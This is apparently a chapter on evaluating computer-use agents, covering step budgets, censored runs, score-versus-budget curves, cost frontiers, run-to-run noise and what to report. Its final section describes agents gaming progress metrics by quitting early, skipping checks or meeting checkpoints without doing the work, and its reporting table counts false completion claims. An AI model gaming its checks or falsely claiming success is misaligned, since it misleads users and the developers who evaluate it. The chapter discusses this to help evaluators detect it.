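The evaluator's step limit partly determines how long an agent can go on checking, repairing or wasting steps. Suppose an agent is still working on the expenses task when it reaches its 100-step budget. The evaluator can't tell whether the agent would finish with more steps or never finish. Statisticians call such an observation censored. It doesn't show that the agent takes 100 steps to fail, because the budget ended the run.

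Some benchmarks count running out of steps as failure. *LabOSBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated scientific instruments, marks a subtask as failed once the agent has used up its 50 steps. But its log records whether a run ended in success, at the step limit or in an error, so anyone with the log can tell these outcomes apart.

A larger budget could help only the runs that hit the cap, so their share also limits the possible gain. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the Odysseys tasks within 100 steps and hit the cap on 39%. With unlimited steps, it could complete at most 83.5% if it otherwise behaved the same way.

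### Choosing a budget

A sensible way to set the budget is to pilot the agent that takes the most steps and raise the limit until few unfinished runs reach it. Money may run out before then. Jang and colleagues paid about $2.50 per task for Opus at 100 steps, or $500 for one pass through their 200 tasks. An evaluator who can't afford a higher limit can still report the share of runs that the limit cut off.

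The same step limit allows some agents more actions than others. On Odysseys, GPT-5.4 batches its actions, so a 100-step budget allows it about twice as many actions as Opus. A second limit, on time or money, makes the comparison fairer and stops agents that do too much in one step. In their main runs, Aggarwal and colleagues set a deadline of 11 hours per task in addition to each harness's own limit.

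The evaluator also has to decide whether to tell the agent its budget. *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* (Zhang, Sharma et al., 2026) adds a notice to every step, with instructions that change as the budget is used: avoid redundant actions in the first half, prioritize the deliverable from the halfway point, and produce the best available result immediately in the last quarter. This suits real work, where a rough document is usually better than none. But an agent told its budget may work differently under 100 steps than under 200, so the first 100 steps of a 200-step run no longer show what it would do with a budget of 100.

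### Drawing progress against budget

One budget gives one point, and a curve is more informative. Let $P_i(t)$ be the progress on task $i$ after step $t$, and let $T_i$ be the step at which that run ended. The average progress at budget $b$ is

$$C(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i\big(\min(b, T_i)\big).$$

The minimum keeps an agent's last score after it stops. The table applies this to the four invented runs of the expenses task, assuming that by step 6 run A had met two checkpoints and the other runs had each met one.

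| Budget | A | B | C | D | Average, last score carried forward | Average of runs still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 steps | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 58 steps | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 steps | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Progress in the last column drops sharply after step 58 because the successful runs had ended and only D was left.

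An evaluator can get the whole curve of score against budget from one set of long runs by scoring saved states, as long as the agent doesn't know its budget. *SceneActBench* (2026), a test of agents that work on 3D scenes, did this for budgets of 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12 to 28 points depending on the agent, and the ranking changed as the budget grew, so a leaderboard at a single budget would have favored some agents because of the budget chosen.

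Separate runs at each budget take more compute, but they also work for agents that know the limit. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested written guidance for coding agents at 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. At 50 steps, the agent performed worse with one kind of guidance than with simpler alternatives. The agent had enough steps to reproduce and trace the bug as instructed, but often not enough to write the fix. Anyone testing only at 50 steps would have rejected guidance that needed a larger budget to help.

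### What the published sweeps show

In the 100-step Odysseys runs, completion rates stayed near zero for about 15 steps, climbed between 20 and 70, and rose more slowly after about 80. Opus kept improving when given a 200-step budget. Its completion rate rose from 44.5% at step 100 to 50.5% at 120, 59.5% at 150, 67.0% at 180 and 76.5% at 200. The earlier slowdown probably came from the mix of tasks, since by step 100 Opus had completed 97.8% of the easy tasks and only 11.0% of the hard ones.

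The curve was still rising at step 200, when 29 of the 200 runs hit the cap. Jang and colleagues calculate that Opus would complete 86.0% of the tasks if every capped run eventually succeeded. Adding all 29 to the 153 completed tasks would give 91%, so 10 of the capped runs must already have met every checkpoint without stopping. Assuming that the other 19 would all succeed is optimistic. In one capped run, Opus spent 140 of its 200 steps comparing hotel rates for a birthday weekend in New York and never wrote the trip summary.

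Qwen 3.5-9B had completed one of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and no more by step 200, while Opus went from about 10% to 65% on the same tasks. Only eight of Qwen's runs hit the cap, so even if all eight had eventually succeeded, its completion rate would have been 11.8%. More steps alone won't make this agent succeed on most of these tasks. The model may still have the ability, since a different harness or a prompt to continue might change how it uses the steps.

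GPT-5.5's flat curve on OSWorld 2.0 is harder to interpret. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a plateau, with a completion rate near 14% at 150, 300 and 500 steps. The main results table gives 13.0%, a difference of about one task. GPT-5.5 averaged only 95 steps under the 500-step limit, so the larger budgets probably didn't affect most of its runs. The curve shows that raising the cap doesn't help GPT-5.5 as it currently behaves, but a continuation test would be needed to show whether it could have gained more by working longer.

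### Finding the agents that no other agent beats

Once progress and cost are both measured, the evaluator can discard some agents without deciding how much a point of progress is worth. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The agents that no other agent dominates form the Pareto frontier. Here are seven of the 21 configurations that Aggarwal and colleagues ran on their OSWorld 2.0 subset.

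| Agent | Mean partial score | Seconds per task | Cost per task | On the score–cost frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 76.9% | 1,237 | $8.18 | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 75.0% | 914 | $7.39 | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 68.2% | 904 | $6.34 | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 60.2% | 3,059 | $5.02 | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 59.9% | 2,052 | $2.91 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 (low) | 52.1% | 1,386 | $10.01 | no |
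| Muse Spark 1.3 (minimal) | 34.0% | 1,516 | $0.39 | yes |

Opus 5 is off the frontier because Astra (low) scores higher, finishes sooner and costs less. An agent can be on the frontier and still be poor value. Gemini at high effort is on it only because it scores a fraction of a point more than at medium effort, for an extra $2.10 per task.

The choice between frontier agents depends on how much a finished task is worth. Astra (high) scores about 15 points higher than Gemini (medium) and costs $4.48 more. If a finished task is worth $V$ and partial work is worth its share of that, Astra is worth the extra money when $0.151V > 4.48$, or when a task is worth more than about $30. If unfinished work has no value, the calculation should use completion rates instead.

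The frontier also depends on the benchmark. On the easier OSWorld subset, Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) and Astra (xhigh) both score 91.6% in about 127 seconds, but Gemini costs $0.11 and Astra costs $0.71, so Astra is not on the score–cost frontier. Gemini is not on the score–time frontier because it takes 127.1 seconds, slightly longer than Astra's 126.8.

A difference of 0.3 seconds is too small to justify choosing one agent over another. The score–time frontier changes easily between runs, as five runs of Astra (low) show. In one, it scored 87.6% in 86.1 seconds, and Opus 5 (low) would have dominated it with the same score in 85.9 seconds. In the other four, it scored 91.6% in about 90 seconds, which would have removed Astra (xhigh) from the frontier. Testing on a subset of tasks adds further error. When Aggarwal and colleagues compared the frontier from 50 tasks with the one from all 295, the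 subset recovered two of the three frontier agents. Treating agents close to the frontier as tied is safer than drawing a sharp line.

The slope between two agents on the frontier also doesn't show what either would gain from using more tokens. *OSWorld 2.0* calculates that the first 14% of completed tasks takes about 37,000 written tokens per task with GPT-5.5, and that each further point takes another 25,000 to 30,000. But the further points come from switching to Claude models, not from giving GPT-5.5 more tokens.

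### Separating real differences from noise

Over its five runs, Astra (low) averaged 90.8% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The whole spread came from two tasks that both failed in the same run. Other agents are less steady:

- *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, describes an agent that earned 19 of 28 points on a task in one run and none in another.
- *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents in PowerPoint, reports standard deviations of 4 to 5 points in the success rate of OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview, and 1.2 to 2.0 in its average number of steps.
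- *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two identical sets of first attempts by a coding agent. Of 980 tasks, 11.5% flipped between pass and fail, although the model's randomness setting was zero.

The 1.8 points measure how much Astra's score varies between runs on these 50 tasks, not how much it would change on 50 different ones. If the tasks were a random sample, a completion rate $p$ over $N$ tasks would have a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For Astra's 87.2%, that is 4.7 points, more than twice the spread between its runs. Repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce that error.

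Comparing two agents task by task does help, because a task that is hard for both then affects neither side of the comparison. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, combined repeated runs of the same OSWorld tasks with paired tests of this kind. In the earlier invented comparison on 100 tasks, agent P leads agent Q by 55% to 45%, with 15 tasks that only P completed and 5 that only Q completed. If the evaluator treats the two rates as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is 7.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from −4 to +24. The paired version uses only the tasks on which the agents disagree:

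$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 + 0.05 - 0.10^2}{100}} \approx 0.044$$

The interval is now about +1 to +19, so P's lead is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. By the same formula, if two agents disagree on a fifth of the tasks, an evaluator needs about 620 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. With the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the difference would have to be about 12 points for the same chance of detection.

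Ratios such as cost per completed task have no equally simple formula, but resampling works for all of them. The evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps both agents' results for each task together. They then recalculate each agent's ratio and the difference between the two, and repeat the whole process several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of those differences. Multiple runs of the same task also have to stay together, because five runs of one task aren't five independent tasks.

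Repeated runs matter most for cost per completed task. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that, over three runs of each baseline agent, this ratio was up to 3.45 times as noisy as cost alone, because noise in the success rate also affects it.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports two further figures from repeated runs, following earlier advice. Pass@k is the share of tasks with at least one success in $k$ attempts, and pass^k is the share with success in all $k$. Astra (low) has a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 84%. Pass^k matters more to someone who will run the agent unattended.

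Training adds another source of variation. Sahu and Pandey retrained one agent many times and found that results depended heavily on which training data was drawn and on unexplained differences between training runs. Retesting the same trained model gave almost identical results, but that test used fixed screenshots, so it doesn't show that whole runs are repeatable. On the hardest correction they tried to teach, about 60% of the training runs succeeded around 80% of the time and the rest around 9%, so an average with a standard deviation describes neither group. They estimate that with this much variation, a single training run would make a real 7.7-point improvement look like a decline about a third of the time or more. Comparing training methods therefore requires repeating the training as well as the test.

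### What to put in the report

The example entries below are for agent P, with a budget of 100 steps. The figures that weren't in the earlier comparison are also invented.

| What to report | Example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 55% within 100 steps | shows how much work needs no finishing by hand |
| Partial score | 71% | distinguishes nearly finished tasks from untouched ones |
| Cost per task, in every unit | 48.3 steps, 61 actions, 9 minutes, $1.10, with tokens listed by price class | the ranking can change with the unit |
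| Cost per completed task | $2.00, before review | includes the cost of failed runs |
| Endings by type | 55 correct completions, 24 false claims, 6 gave up, 15 capped | an agent that quits needs a different fix from one that runs out of steps |
| Share of runs capped | 15%, none of them complete | shows how much a larger budget could add |
| Uncertainty | completion 45% to 65%; lead over Q 1 to 19 points | shows whether the ranking could be chance |
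| Settings | model and harness versions, reasoning effort, batching, budget, judge | the score belongs to the whole set-up |

Reports should list infeasible tasks and crashed runs on their own lines. Epoch AI already records several of these items for each OSWorld 2.0 result, including the reasoning and tool settings, step budget and estimated cost. Adding how each run ended and the share of capped runs would help readers tell a plateau like GPT-5.5's from a real limit.

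Two evaluations of GPT-5.4-mini on Odysseys show why the table should include the settings. Jang and colleagues reported a completion rate of 10.5% with 41.7 steps per task, while Zhang and colleagues reported 42.0% with 38 steps. Both used the same 200 tasks and a 100-step cap, but Zhang and colleagues' judge assessed all of a task's checkpoints in one pass instead of one at a time, and the harness may also have differed. A reader who saw only the model's name and scores might conclude that the model had improved fourfold.

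### When a ratio becomes a training target

Developers will be tempted to train agents on whichever ratio the report puts first. An agent rewarded for progress per step can raise its score by quitting after the easy checkpoints, skipping checks, or packing more actions into each step, none of which necessarily helps the user. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it.

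Sahu and Pandey trained an agent to stop after placing an order, and it stopped on 97% of the test screens. But stopping was correct on all of those screens, so an agent that always stopped would have scored 100%. When trained on only eight examples, the agent stopped on some unfinished tasks. They fixed this by adding a separate model that accepted the stop only if the task was complete.

Cutting the steps per task can increase the steps per completed task. Zhang and colleagues compared two systems in which a manager model splits an Odysseys task among several agents. With Qwen3.6-27B as the working agent, one manager often canceled subtasks that were going badly within 10 steps. Its system used 187 steps per task and completed 28.5% of the tasks, while the other used 198 steps and completed 44.0%. That is about 656 steps per completed task for the first system and 450 for the second. The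 systems also passed work between agents differently, so early cancellation explains only part of the gap.

A safer reward subtracts the cost from the value of the work instead of dividing by it. Suppose the earlier ten-checkpoint task is worth $20 when finished and each step costs 10 cents. The agent that quits after 6 steps with three checkpoints earns $6.00 − $0.60 = $5.40. The one that finishes in 40 steps earns $20.00 − $4.00 = $16.00, although its progress per step is half as high. This reward still depends on the checkpoints, and an agent under training will find any that it can satisfy without doing the work. The developer therefore needs a separate set of tasks and checks kept out of training, and should look there for falling completion rates and a growing share of false claims.
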